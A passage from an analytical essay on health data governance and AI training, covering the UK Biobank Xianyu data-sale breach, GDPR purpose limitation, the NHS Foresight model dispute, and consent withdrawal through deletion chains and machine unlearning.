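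Most of these steps rely on self-reporting by the institution. UK Biobank may audit a recipient, but the recipient writes the yearly report and gives the final confirmation of deletion. The volunteers sign none of these agreements, so they depend on UK Biobank to enforce them.

### Pooling brain recordings under different agreements

An agreement of this kind covers one project, but AI developers often want data from many. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* examines models that developers train on recordings of brain activity and can adapt to many tasks. A traditional epilepsy detector might need about 80 hours of recordings, while a model called BrainWave used more than 40,000. Developers collect that much by combining hospital archives, university studies and data from consumer devices.

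One popular source is an archive from Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia, which holds seizure recordings collected from over 14,000 patients in the early 2000s. Emotiv, a neuromarketing and consumer wellness company, trained a model on this archive and its own data. Another firm, Neurosity, has published a model built with the Temple recordings and probably data from its own device.

Older methods limited the uses of such an archive because developers had to train models on labelled examples, such as "seizure" and "no seizure". Seizure recordings therefore mostly went into models about seizures. Developers of newer models train them to predict hidden parts of a recording. This needs no labels, and the resulting models can serve almost any purpose. A surveillance company could download a published model and adapt it to track employees' stress or attention, which neither the patients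 nor the model's makers would have expected.

Suppose a team pools epilepsy recordings from patients who agreed to medical research, recordings from users of a meditation app with very loose terms, and data from volunteers in a study of treatments for cognitive decline. *Training Data Governance* recommends treating the strictest terms as the default for now. That is a sensible rule, but agreements can restrict different things. If the hospital bans commercial use and the cognitive study lets companies use its data only for work on cognitive decline, neither agreement is stricter overall. As with Ruth's and Daniel's records, the team could do only what both allow, which is non-commercial research on cognitive decline.

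Publishing the model makes those limits very hard to keep, because people who download the weights haven't signed any agreement. *Training Data Governance* therefore recommends controlled access when the risks are unclear. It also recommends that developers read the original consent terms of old datasets and exclude any whose collectors never considered this kind of training, unless they get further authorisation or have a strong justification. Applying this strictly could exclude much of the older data, and the paper predicts that many people will feel medical benefit justifies using it anyway.

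### What UK Biobank's volunteers agreed to

UK Biobank recruited its 500,000 participants between 2006 and 2010. They agreed that researchers anywhere in the world, in universities or industry, could use their data for health-related research in the public interest. That wording clearly allowed hospitals in China with approved health projects to use the data, though whether it covers every approved project depends on the arguments over broad consent.

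From 2012, approved researchers downloaded copies of UK Biobank data to work on at their own institutions, and by mid-2024 they had done so for more than 4,000 projects. In *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, Rocher and Morley recount a *Guardian* investigation of March 2026, which found that researchers had repeatedly and accidentally uploaded data to the code-sharing site GitHub. Journals commonly ask researchers to publish their analysis code, and some researchers uploaded the data along with it. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for over 400,000 participants. UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal notices to get such material removed.

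UK Biobank stresses that the data are de-identified and that, as far as it knows, nobody has identified a participant without that person's cooperation. The *Guardian* identified one cooperating participant from two easily known facts. A participant's friends or colleagues might know such facts, so the test is some evidence of a real risk. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety, because someone who secretly identified a participant would have no reason to report it.

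### The listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that its participants' records were for sale on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that might be relevant. Most offered help with analysis or summary statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer records of individual people. One of the three advertised coded health records for all 500,000 participants.

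The records had no names, addresses or exact dates of birth. According to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026), the technology minister Ian Murray told Parliament that they could include sex, age, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status, lifestyle habits and measurements from biological samples.

UK Biobank records what it supplies to each project, so its analysts could trace the data. For the first listing, staff posed as a buyer and got screenshots from the seller, which the analysts linked to an approved project. For another listing, a contractor obtained an extract of the data. The table gives the results as of June.

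| Listing | Project to which analysts traced the data | Explanation so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project used a colleague's login |
| Second | A screenshot matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset on offer matched one at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital | None |
| Third | Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee who wasn't registered on the project used a registered researcher's account |

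UK Biobank banned the Second Xiangya and Tongji hospitals. It also banned Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and its partner, the China-Japan Union Hospital, though it may revisit that decision. After the news broke, another anonymous report accused a Chinese training company, MUMDATA, of unauthorised use of participants' data. Analysts couldn't link the sample they received to a particular project, but they traced a screenshot in the company's teaching materials to Soochow University.

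These accounts come largely from the institutions themselves, and the committee acknowledges that UK Biobank had little chance to check them. The committee was not fully independent, because it included the chair of the access committee whose procedures were in question. It did hire an outside risk expert.

Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. The campaign group medConfidential is unconvinced, and its *reply to smc exchange* (2026) states that the data have "all leaked" and that the committee's report doesn't say so. The committee's evidence doesn't establish that all the data leaked, but it can't rule out other copies, since nobody knows who the sellers were working for.

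Once UK Biobank learned of the listings, the agreement gave it clear grounds to demand explanations, require deletion and impose bans. But the agreement did not help detect the listings, and UK Biobank's own monitoring had missed them. According to the risk expert, UK Biobank might never have known about them without the email.

Vetting also failed in the two cases with an explanation, because the people who took the data had never been vetted. An institution can promise that only registered researchers will have access, but keeping that promise depends on its control over its own staff and students. Under the overlap model, a buyer of the records would have had no permission, because the agreement banned any transfer.

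### Copies that nobody can account for

The sellers took data from UK Biobank's online platform, but the data that institutions downloaded earlier may be a bigger problem. Before August 2024, about 1,500 research institutions had permission to download data under their agreements. Separately, the committee reports that about 700 institutions with expired agreements have not confirmed that they deleted their copies, though the duty to delete still applies. About 200 institutions have exemptions from the 2024 ban on downloads, typically until the end of 2026.

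An institution may have deleted the data without confirming it, perhaps because the researcher in charge moved to another job or the reminder went to an address no longer in use. A signed confirmation also doesn't prove that no copy is left on a former student's laptop. The committee wants UK Biobank to use its right to audit, starting with the riskiest cases. That is probably the best available remedy, but an auditor can check only the places that an institution knows about.

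Nobody knows how many copies of the participants' records exist. The agreement's terms still apply to every copy, but UK Biobank can enforce them only on the copies it finds.

### The warning about trained weights

The committee also sees "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt an AI model trained on individual participants' records to reproduce them. It wants an expedited review of this risk as part of a wider study of re-identification.

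The committee doesn't cite a case involving UK Biobank's data, but *Training Data Governance* reports that researchers have extracted medical data from language models trained or fine-tuned on such data. Nobody knows whether the same would work on brain models. An attacker might have to enter a distinctive piece of one person's recording and see whether the model completed it. A model that only outputs a person's risk of heart disease would reveal much less to an attacker than one that generates text or whole records.

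The warning exposes a gap in the deletion rule. At the end of a project, an institution must delete participants' data, but it keeps and publishes its results. A trained model could count as data or as a result. If someone can extract records from the model, treating it as a result would let a copy of the data remain after the agreement ends. The committee's figures cover institutions and projects, so they don't show how many models researchers have trained on downloaded copies.

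### Why so few people withdrew

Participants can leave UK Biobank at any time without giving a reason. After the breach, the charity wrote to all the participants it could still contact, about 425,000 people. It sent about 313,000 emails between 28 April and 1 May, and about 112,000 letters by 7 May. By 22 May it had received 276 withdrawal requests, about one for every 1,500 people contacted. Of the people who made them, 158 had confirmed their withdrawal, 9 had changed their minds and 109 hadn't yet decided. Most of those who confirmed chose the fullest option, which ends all further use.

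One explanation is that participants still trust UK Biobank, or at least still want to support its research. They knew more than people usually do about a misuse of their data, because the charity had written to them individually. UK Biobank also received 1,716 calls and emails about the breach, far more than the number of withdrawal requests, so many people were worried enough to get in touch but didn't ask to leave. British patients have opted out of schemes they distrusted. Rocher and Morley note that 1.5 million people opted out over care.data, and that opt-outs almost doubled in one month in 2021 after a similar plan. However, those schemes covered patients who, unlike UK Biobank's participants, had never volunteered.

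The other explanation is that many people didn't read the message, or thought that leaving wasn't worth the trouble. The number of emails UK Biobank sent doesn't show how many people read them. Someone who asked to leave might receive more information and then have to confirm how far they wanted to withdraw, and by 22 May two in five of the requests were waiting for an answer. That was only about two weeks after the last letters, and the committee had not yet published its findings, including the figures on missing confirmations of deletion. Some participants may reasonably have concluded that withdrawing would do nothing about data already on sale.

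Withdrawals after earlier news stories complicate both explanations. After newspapers reported that insurance companies were using the data, 31 people confirmed that they were leaving, and after reports on Chinese researchers' access, 166 did. About as many as this second group had left by 22 May after the attempt to sell the data, even though every participant had received a personal message. If lack of awareness were the main reason people stayed, the messages should have raised the total well above that. This slightly favours the explanation that participants still support the research, though the stories are hard to compare because they upset people for different reasons.

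Even if participants do trust UK Biobank, that wouldn't show that they accept what the sellers did. The committee found that the biggest cause of dissatisfaction was the timing of the news, because many people first heard about the breach from the media. A short survey of people who stayed would be more informative than the number who left. It could cover whether they had read the message, knew that old copies might still exist, and had considered leaving.

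About 57,000 participants had died since joining. Their consent covers use after death, but they can't reconsider it.

### Keeping the data in one place

Before the breach, UK Biobank had already begun to replace downloads with its Research Analysis Platform, a UK cloud service where all approved researchers have been able to work on the data since 2021. In 2024 the platform became the default, and the charity blocked downloads of the files it supplied. Researchers could still export their own results without any check for participants' records.

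*Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), published by the campaign group medConfidential in March, a month before the breach, pointed out that the platform seemed to lack output checks and had not been independently assessed. UK Biobank knew about the gap, having agreed with the government and NHS England in 2025 not to put family doctors' records on the platform until output checks were in place. Other health data on half a million people were already there, protected by training, policy and after-the-fact monitoring. UK Biobank had started designing an automated check, partly because it estimated that checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff.

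An output check deals with the failure that led to the Xianyu listings. It would certainly make such a theft much harder, but the committee's view that it should make a repeat impossible seems too confident, since any check can miss something. Keeping data on the platform also prevents most accidental uploads to GitHub, because researchers have no file of participants' records to upload. When a project ends, UK Biobank can close the account instead of waiting for a promise of deletion. A participant's withdrawal would then take effect in one place for all future work.

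The platform can't bring back copies that researchers downloaded before 2024. It also does little to check what researchers use the data for, as Grech and Pace warned about the European Health Data Space's secure environments. The committee describes researchers who use data for a different health project, for something other than health research, or for a purpose that is legitimate in their own country but that the agreement forbids. An output check looks for participants' records, so it could pass a forbidden analysis whose results contain only averages. Trained models would also be hard to check. Their weights contain no rows of data to spot, so somebody would have to test what each model reveals.

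Closing the platform also disrupted research. UK Biobank suspended it on 23 April and emailed 28,582 researchers, some of whom said they had missed, or might miss, thesis deadlines and funding milestones. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with expert comment, warned that treating every researcher as a risk would "throttle the science", and praised UK Biobank for choosing a secure platform instead.

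Reopening took much longer than planned. UK Biobank first told researchers to expect access in early May. Its chief executive, Rory Collins, then announced in a notice, *UKB-RAP*, that access would return in phases from September, but the platform was still closed on 10 September. The Chinese news organisation Caixin reported in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) that Collins announced on 22 October that an independent security firm had found that the platform met its requirements. The charity still needed approval from the government and the national bodies that control health data before researchers could return in stages.

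By early December the platform was starting to reopen or about to. University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a meeting on 16 December, describes a "staged reopening" and says researchers will get advice on what they can take off the platform. The committee had expected checks to be manual at first and the automated system to be complete between April and June 2027. The last projects that hold downloaded copies under the old three-year agreements are due to end by April 2027.

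## Whether AI training is a new purpose

UK Biobank's platform can stop researchers from taking participants' records away, but someone still has to judge whether their work is what participants agreed to. European data protection law addresses this with a rule called purpose limitation. The rule is easy to apply when the old and new uses are both simple to describe, but harder when the new use is a model that can do thousands of things. Ruth's developer has a smaller version of this problem because it wants to use a record given for heart research in a model of many diseases.

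### The rule and its test

Under the GDPR, an organisation may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use the data in a way incompatible with those purposes. In a 2013 opinion, the group of EU regulators that preceded the EDPB gave "future research" as an example of a purpose that usually needs more detail.

The opinion also describes a shop that delivers a box of vegetables every week. Using the customer's address for each delivery continues the original purpose. If the shop passes her details to a business contact who has opened a butcher's, it can't assume that this is compatible with that purpose.

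For cases in between, the GDPR lists five factors:

- how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the organisation
- how sensitive the data are
- what the new use could do to the person
- what safeguards there are, such as encryption

A compatible purpose need not be the same as the original purpose. These factors are used to decide whether a use is close enough and safe enough to go ahead, not whether the person agreed to it. In the overlap model, a use can be compatible and still fall outside *R*.

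Reuse for scientific research counts as compatible with the original purpose if the organisation has suitable safeguards, such as using no more data than it needs. Under the GDPR's preamble, "scientific research" should be read broadly to include technological development and privately funded work, so a company training a medical model could try to claim that its reuse of data qualifies. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle data, took the narrower view in 2020 that research should aim to add to society's knowledge and not mainly serve private interests.

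Regulators are stricter about data collected by consent. In its 2020 guidelines, the EDPB said that an organisation relying on consent needs additional consent for another purpose, unless a different legal ground fits the situation better. Consent must be specific, so it covers only the stated purpose. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has a similar rule with limited exceptions.

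If Ruth's biobank relied on her consent, it would normally have to ask her again before using her file for a general risk model, but if it relied on the public interest, it might be able to treat the model as compatible research without contacting her. The organisation that asked permission therefore has less freedom than the one that didn't. This is odd, but I think it is defensible, because asking someone for permission implies that the answer matters. An organisation that asks, and then switches to another legal ground when the permission doesn't cover a new use, has misled the person about how much control they had.

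### One consent for several organisations

Telephone directories are a clear case of one consent covering many companies that hold the same data. A customer of the Belgian company Telenet didn't want his number in public directories. Telenet passed its subscribers' details to Proximus, which published directories, and Proximus removed his number when he asked. Telenet then sent a routine update that didn't mark the number as private, and Proximus listed it again. Belgium's data protection authority fined Proximus €20,000, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union.

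In *Proximus* (2022), the court held that a directory publisher needs the subscriber's consent, but that one consent also covers other companies that receive his details, provided they use them for the same purpose. The subscriber doesn't have to know every publisher's name when he agrees.

The reasoning goes back to a 2011 case about Deutsche Telekom. The court found that a subscriber's consent to appear in a public directory also covers a second directory, because appearing there affects him no differently. But it required that the telephone company had told him it might pass his details to other publishers, and that nobody use them for anything except a directory.

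In the overlap model, the subscriber's *R* specifies a purpose but not a user. Ruth's consent could have worked the same way. If the biobank had told her that it would share her file with other heart researchers, the repository's scientists and anyone after them doing the same work could have relied on her original consent. But her form didn't mention sharing, so the comparison already fails for the repository. For the developer, it also fails because the model covers diseases that Ruth never agreed to help with.

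*Proximus* is also an unusually easy case because everyone knows what a telephone directory is, so "the same purpose" needs hardly any interpretation. "Research into heart disease" needs a lot more, and each company in Ruth's chain has a reason to interpret it broadly.

### A closed list in India and a looser rule proposed in Europe

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 has no compatibility test. A company may use personal data only for the purpose to which the person consented, or for one of a fixed list of "legitimate uses". The list includes medical emergencies, epidemics, certain state functions, court orders and some employment purposes. It also covers data that a person volunteers for a stated purpose. In the Act's example, a customer gives a pharmacy her mobile number so that it can text her a receipt. The pharmacy may send the receipt, but nothing on the list would let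 it use her number to develop a product.

Under these rules, Ruth's developer couldn't argue that a model of many diseases is close enough to heart research. It would have to ask her or find its use on the list. But the Act doesn't apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, and it largely exempts research and statistics that meet government standards and don't lead to decisions about a particular person. A developer might fit training under the research exemption, since training a model doesn't involve a decision about Ruth, though an insurer that later used the model on her would be making one.

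The European Commission proposed loosening the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Reuse for scientific research would count as compatible regardless of the five factors, and the definition of research would expressly allow commercial aims. Developers could rely on legitimate interest to train AI models, unless another law required consent or people's own interests outweighed the developer's. People would have an unconditional right to object. The proposal would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that a coded file might not count as personal for a company that couldn't identify anyone in it.

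The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed that last change in a joint opinion in February 2026. The proposal will become law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both adopt it, and either can insist on amendments.

These changes would give the developer more ways to proceed without Ruth's agreement, but none would extend what she agreed to. Her right to object would be of little use, since she doesn't know the developer exists.

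### Models with no single use

Training a model to detect heart failure can count as a new method of heart research because the model has a particular use. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so the only identifiable purpose of training it is to make the model.

The French data protection authority, CNIL, accepts that developers can't list every future use of a general-purpose model. Its guidance asks them to state the type of model and its technically feasible functions, such as a language model that can answer questions and summarise text. This is practical, but it tells people what the model can do instead of what it will be used for. Someone who reads that a model can summarise text still doesn't know whether a hospital or a debt collector will use it.

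Purposes can also change after training. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish seven states of information: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon. They hold that each raises its own questions about legal basis. For example, Ruth's smoking is a collected fact, her estimated risk of a stroke is an inferred one, and an insurer that raises her premium acts on that estimate. Permission to collect the fact that she smokes doesn't settle whether the inference or the premium increase is allowed.

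Pistilli and Trevelin go further and argue that consent in its traditional form can't cover AI training properly. They give three reasons.

The first problem is scope, because consent has to be specific and informed, but nobody can describe everything a generative model will produce. For example, a voice actor might let a company use recordings to make audiobooks. A model trained on those recordings could also produce hate speech, political endorsements or financial advice in the actor's voice. As later companies fine-tune the model, its outputs move further from anything the actor had in mind.

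This argument is strong for models that imitate people but weaker for training in general. A company that controls its model can agree not to let anyone generate political speech with it, so the actor could consent to training on condition that the company limits the outputs. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA has made deals with AI voice companies that give actors some say over how their voices are used, although Pistilli and Trevelin think it unclear how much protection these deals provide. Ruth's model has far fewer possible outputs. It gives the probability of each disease on a list, and a biobank could print that list on a form. It would be much harder for her to foresee who will use the probabilities.

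Pistilli and Trevelin's second reason is time. A patient consents to an operation that ends, whereas a model can stay in use for decades. Developers keep changing it, and people may train new models on its outputs. Each step weakens the connection with the original permission. Pistilli and Trevelin call this "consent decay". A company that takes over a model often lacks the original dataset, so it couldn't ask people for consent again.

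Age alone doesn't seem to end a permission. Someone who agrees to appear in a biography can't complain that the book is still in libraries thirty years later. Fine-tuning matters more because it can give a model a use that the person never agreed to, but that objection is about scope rather than age. Time adds a separate problem mainly if the person was entitled to change their mind.

The third reason, which they call the autonomy trap, is that people who consent may reduce their own future choices. Someone who shares financial records helps a lender build a model, and the lender may later use that model to refuse them credit. Consent is supposed to express people's control over their lives, but here it helps others limit that control.

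People often make choices that limit their later options, such as signing a lease, so that effect alone can't invalidate consent. Refusing also may not help, because the lender, like Target, can score people who contributed no data. The argument better supports restricting what lenders do with models, whoever supplied the records.

Near the end of their paper, Pistilli and Trevelin similarly favour an approach that relies less on individual choices and more on firm boundaries for AI systems and their developers.

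### Attaching a purpose to the model

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose such a boundary in *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024). They argue that the law should limit the purposes of trained models as well as those of data. The GDPR applies to personal data, so a model that reveals nobody's data may fall outside it, even if the developer trained it on thousands of medical records. Whoever holds the model can then use it on anyone. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think this gives model holders a great deal of power over other people, and that protecting the training data doesn't limit that power.

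Under a rule like this, Ruth's developer would have to state what its model is for before training it, and that limit would still apply when the developer licensed the model to others. A firm could adapt the model for insurance only if it showed that its purpose was compatible. The overlap model shows the rule's appeal. At present, the terms on Ruth's record usually stop mattering once the developer has trained a model on it, whereas this rule would keep a limit in force after training.

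One objection to limiting data use by purpose is that a general-purpose model has no specific purpose. Regulators would have to forbid such models, accept a purpose so broad that it excludes nothing, or apply the limit only when somebody adapts the model to a task. The last option seems the most workable, but it would leave the general model unrestricted.

Some unplanned uses are valuable. If a heart model also turned out to detect kidney disease early, most of the volunteers whose data trained it would probably be pleased. A compatibility test could allow such uses, but small research teams would find it harder to carry out than large companies would.

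The rule would also be hard to enforce once a developer had published the weights. Unlike a contract, a law would apply to everyone in its territory, including people who downloaded the model anonymously, but a regulator would still have to find out what they were doing with it.

The proposal wouldn't preserve Ruth's consent. If a regulator limited the model to heart research, the result would match her wishes, but it wouldn't depend on her consent.

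### The Foresight model

The dispute over Foresight, a model of patients' medical histories in England, shows that a model's purpose can be hard to identify. Researchers at King's College London and University College London built it to predict the next event in a patient's record, much as ChatGPT predicts the next word. According to ZME Science, the first version, from 2023, used 1.5 million records from London, and the national version uses eight national datasets and builds on Meta's Llama 2 language model.

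NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes data on about 57 million people from November 2018 to December 2023. The data cover over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types, such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions. The researchers' slides, *Foresight-SDE*, report 51 million patients and 13 billion events, and list forecasting demand, predicting risk and simulating clinical trials as possible applications.

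King's College London's announcement, *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (May 2025), emphasised heart attacks, hospital admissions, new diagnoses and earlier treatment. It also said that the datasets were available for COVID-19 research, that the model was restricted to such research for now, and that the researchers were exploring how to widen its scope.

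Some of the data came from general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who hold most patients' long-term records. Each GP practice is legally the controller of its own records and decides what to share (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). GPs had supplied this data for work on the pandemic.

Nobody had asked the patients for consent. The campaign group medConfidential describes the GP dataset as the full coded history of every patient in England who hadn't registered an opt-out with their GP. NHS England didn't apply the separate national opt-out, which medConfidential accepts was legitimate for pandemic work. So there was no *R* of the kind Ruth has. The limit to COVID-19 was a condition of supplying the data, like *T*₁ in the overlap model, and was the main protection for patients who had been given no choice.

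### The doctors' objection and the pause

The Royal College of General Practitioners and the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, have a joint committee on GPs' computer systems. In early June 2025 the committee objected that it hadn't known the GP data was used to train Foresight. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that the committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator.

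The RCGP's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, was concerned that someone had used the data "beyond its scope" and said patients need to trust that nobody uses their data in ways they haven't permitted (RCGP, 2025). Nobody had asked these patients for permission, but many would probably have understood a promise to use their records only for COVID-19 as a promise to them.

NHS England paused the project while its data protection officer reviewed it. *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (Digital Health News, 2025) reports that NHS England defended the project by pointing to a data sharing agreement with the research consortium, which a GP advisory group had reviewed. Only approved researchers could work on the data, inside a secure environment, and staff checked any results before they left. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but, according to NHS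 England, had no access to the data or the model. Chris Tomlinson, one of the project's leaders, argued for using everybody's records because a model has to learn from all kinds of patients, including minorities and people with rare diseases, to help all of them.

These safeguards answer worries about leaks but, as with UK Biobank's platform, they don't settle whether the work had a permitted purpose.

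### The complaint about how the project was approved

medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (July 2025) sets out a complaint for the Information Commissioner's Office. It argues that a COVID-only project approved in 2020 couldn't justify training a general model from 2023. The consortium had permission for a project on COVID-19 and heart disease, which came to cover more than 100 others. A board at the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), approved new projects under it.

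This could explain why NHS England and the doctors gave different accounts. According to minutes that medConfidential quotes, the GP advisory group discussed the umbrella project in June 2020 and July 2021. The group could therefore have reviewed the agreement, as NHS England maintained, without hearing about an AI model that didn't exist yet. medConfidential found no mention of the model in the published minutes.

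NHS England ended this approval route in June 2025. It sent the pending projects to its own data advisory group, which at first didn't support most of them, according to medConfidential. This is some evidence that the earlier reviews were too lenient, but it doesn't apply to Foresight, which the group didn't review.

The complaint also disputes the description of the data as anonymous. Removing names left the dates of medical events in place, so someone could probably identify a mother of three by the dates she gave birth and then see her whole history. But medConfidential acknowledges that the model stayed under NHS England's control, and that the researchers could have done the project safely by following the agreed process.

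### Whether it was COVID-19 research

The GDPR's five factors, which British law kept, are useful for organising the arguments. The table gives one reading of them.

| Factor | For treating the training as compatible | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | The model predicted outcomes related to COVID-19 | It learned over 40,000 types of event, and its makers hoped to go beyond COVID-19 |
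| Context of collection | The NHS holds the records, and the work concerned health | GPs supplied the data in an emergency, and patients had no real choice |
| Sensitivity | The files had no names | They linked years of medical history |
| Consequences | Nobody had used the model on patients | A later version could influence who gets treatment |
| Safeguards | The data and model stayed in a secure environment | GPs' representatives hadn't heard about the model |

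The favourable treatment of research would probably help NHS England on data protection grounds, but it wouldn't remove the separate condition that the GP data were for COVID-19 only. The dispute therefore depends on what counts as "COVID-19 research". The pandemic delayed operations, diagnoses and routine care for millions of people, so a researcher could connect almost any illness to it. If any such connection is enough, the condition would exclude very little. A narrower reading would allow a model that predicts the effects of infection, or of the disruption, but not one intended as a general tool for planning healthcare. The announcement emphasises heart attacks and prevention, which fits the general tool better.

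OpenSAFELY, another platform for research on GP records, widened its purpose more openly. It also began with COVID-19, and Pulse reports that NHS England approved the change and wrote to GP practices about it before the platform expanded to other research. Patients still weren't asked for consent, but doctors and the public could object beforehand.

### What has happened since

The ICO hasn't publicly settled the matter. Its disclosure log, *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), shows that it withheld part of the information when someone requested its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, HDR UK told the ICO that NHS England had made the decisions, and the ICO accepted that NHS England was the controller and that the project concerned COVID-19. medConfidential adds that the ICO found that the project hadn't followed NHS England's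 rules. This is a critic's account, and the investigation report doesn't seem to be public, according to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026).

In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint, which has not yet been peer reviewed. In the passage that medConfidential quotes, they say they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training dataset, used them to predict "direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes", and calculated how accurate the predictions were. NHS England paused their access before they had asked to take the accuracy figures out of the secure environment, so they couldn't publish them.

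The word "indirect" supports the researchers' claim that they kept to COVID-19, but it also shows how broadly they interpreted that limit. medConfidential argues that, without any released results, the benefits claimed in 2025 had no basis. This is a fair criticism of NHS England's page, which states that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits". But it goes too far if it means there was no evidence at all, because the researchers had already published results from an earlier version tested at two NHS trusts.

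medConfidential also treats the preprint as proof that HDR UK controlled access, partly because it tells people who want the data to contact HDR UK first. An address for enquiries is weak evidence of who makes the decisions. The preprint's statement that one of its authors coordinated approvals is somewhat better evidence, though coordinating approvals isn't the same as granting them.

medConfidential reports that a 2026 government direction has since authorised reuse of the GP data beyond COVID-19, which it regards as breaking the original promise. Foresight remains paused, and according to medConfidential nobody has submitted it for approval through the normal process. If the researchers do apply, NHS England could judge the model as a general health tool, without requiring a link between heart attacks and the pandemic. The new direction doesn't make the earlier training COVID-19 research,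 and it doesn't replace patients' consent, which was never sought.

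## Withdrawing consent after copying and training

Unlike the patients whose records were used for Foresight, Ruth gave a consent that she can take back. If she now withdraws from the biobank, every organisation with a copy of her record has to be told and has to delete it, which is mostly administrative work. Anyone who has trained a model on the record also has to decide what to do about the model. That is harder, because the technical methods are limited and because people can reasonably disagree about whether a finished model is still a use of her data.

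### Getting every copy deleted

Suppose that 20 organisations now hold copies, that all of them hear about the withdrawal, and that each deletes its copy with a probability of 95%, whatever the others do. The probability that all 20 copies disappear is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

On average only one organisation fails to delete its copy, but the chance that at least one copy survives is nearly two in three. For the biobank to be 95% sure that every copy had been deleted, each organisation would have to be 99.7% reliable.

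In a reuse chain, notice of a withdrawal usually has to pass from each holder to the next, as the data did. Suppose the 20 organisations form a single line, and each has a 95% chance of both deleting its copy and passing the notice on. The chance of complete deletion is still 36%, but one failure now keeps the notice from everyone further along. On average, only about 12 of the 20 would delete their copies, instead of 19. Real chains branch, so the result would usually fall in between. A rate of 95% may be generous, given that about 700 institutions with expired UK Biobank agreements had not confirmed deletion.

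Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Once consent is withdrawn, the organisation must erase the data unless it has another legal ground for keeping it or an exception applies, such as for research that erasure would seriously impair. Article 19 requires the organisation to tell every recipient about the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person asks, it must also tell her who the recipients are. In *Proximus*, a case about telephone directories, the court held that a regulator may require a company to tell both its supplier and its customers about a withdrawal.

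These duties work only if each organisation knows whom it supplied. The biobank knows it supplied the repository, and the repository may have logged the company's download. But the developer may regard its merged file as anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR. Even a willing developer needs Ruth's code to find her row, and the company may have replaced that code when it merged the files.

Deleted records can also come back, as the subscriber's number did in *Proximus*. To recognize Ruth's record and delete it again, as California requires of data brokers, a holder has to keep something that identifies her, such as a scrambled code, after deleting the rest.

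### Training again without the record

The surest way to take Ruth's record out of a model is to delete it from the training dataset and train a new model from scratch, since a record that was never in the dataset can't have affected the weights. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that researchers often call this the "gold standard" of machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training data from a trained model. Retraining is often too expensive for the largest models because each run starts over, and thousands of people might withdraw at different times.

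Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, define what a cheaper method has to match. Training involves chance, for example in the order in which the computer reads the records, so two runs on the same data can produce different weights. The definition therefore compares probabilities instead of individual models. Write *D* for everybody else's records and *A*(*D*) for whatever model a training run on *D* happens to produce. Let *U* be the model that a developer ends up with after training on *D* plus Ruth's record and then unlearning her record. The method counts as unlearning if, for every set *M* of possible models,

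$$\Pr[U \in M] = \Pr[A(D) \in M]$$

In other words, the developer is exactly as likely to end up with any given model as if it had never had Ruth's record.

This strict standard excludes differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one record can affect a model, because the limit can't be zero unless the model learns nothing. A developer might argue that Ruth has no reason to mind an influence that small. That seems a fair answer to someone worried about leaks, but Ruth's withdrawal was a request to stop using her record.

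### Splitting the data in advance

Bourtoule and colleagues propose a way to make retraining cheaper, which they call SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated" training. It works like this:

1. The developer divides the records at random into *S* equal parts, with each person in only one part.
2. It trains a separate sub-model on each part. The sub-models exchange nothing, so Ruth's record affects only one of them.
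3. Within each part, it adds the records in slices and saves the weights before each new slice.
4. To make a prediction, it runs all the sub-models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote.
5. When Ruth withdraws, it deletes her record and retrains only her sub-model, starting from the last weights it saved before her slice.

How much work this saves depends on how many parts a batch of withdrawals touches. One random withdrawal misses a given part with probability 1 − 1/*S*, so *k* withdrawals all miss it with probability (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*. The expected number of parts to retrain is therefore

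$$S\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^{k}\right)$$

With 20 parts, this gives the following results.

| Withdrawals handled together | Expected parts to retrain | Share of a full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 30 | 15.7 | 79% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
| 158 | 19.99 | 100% |

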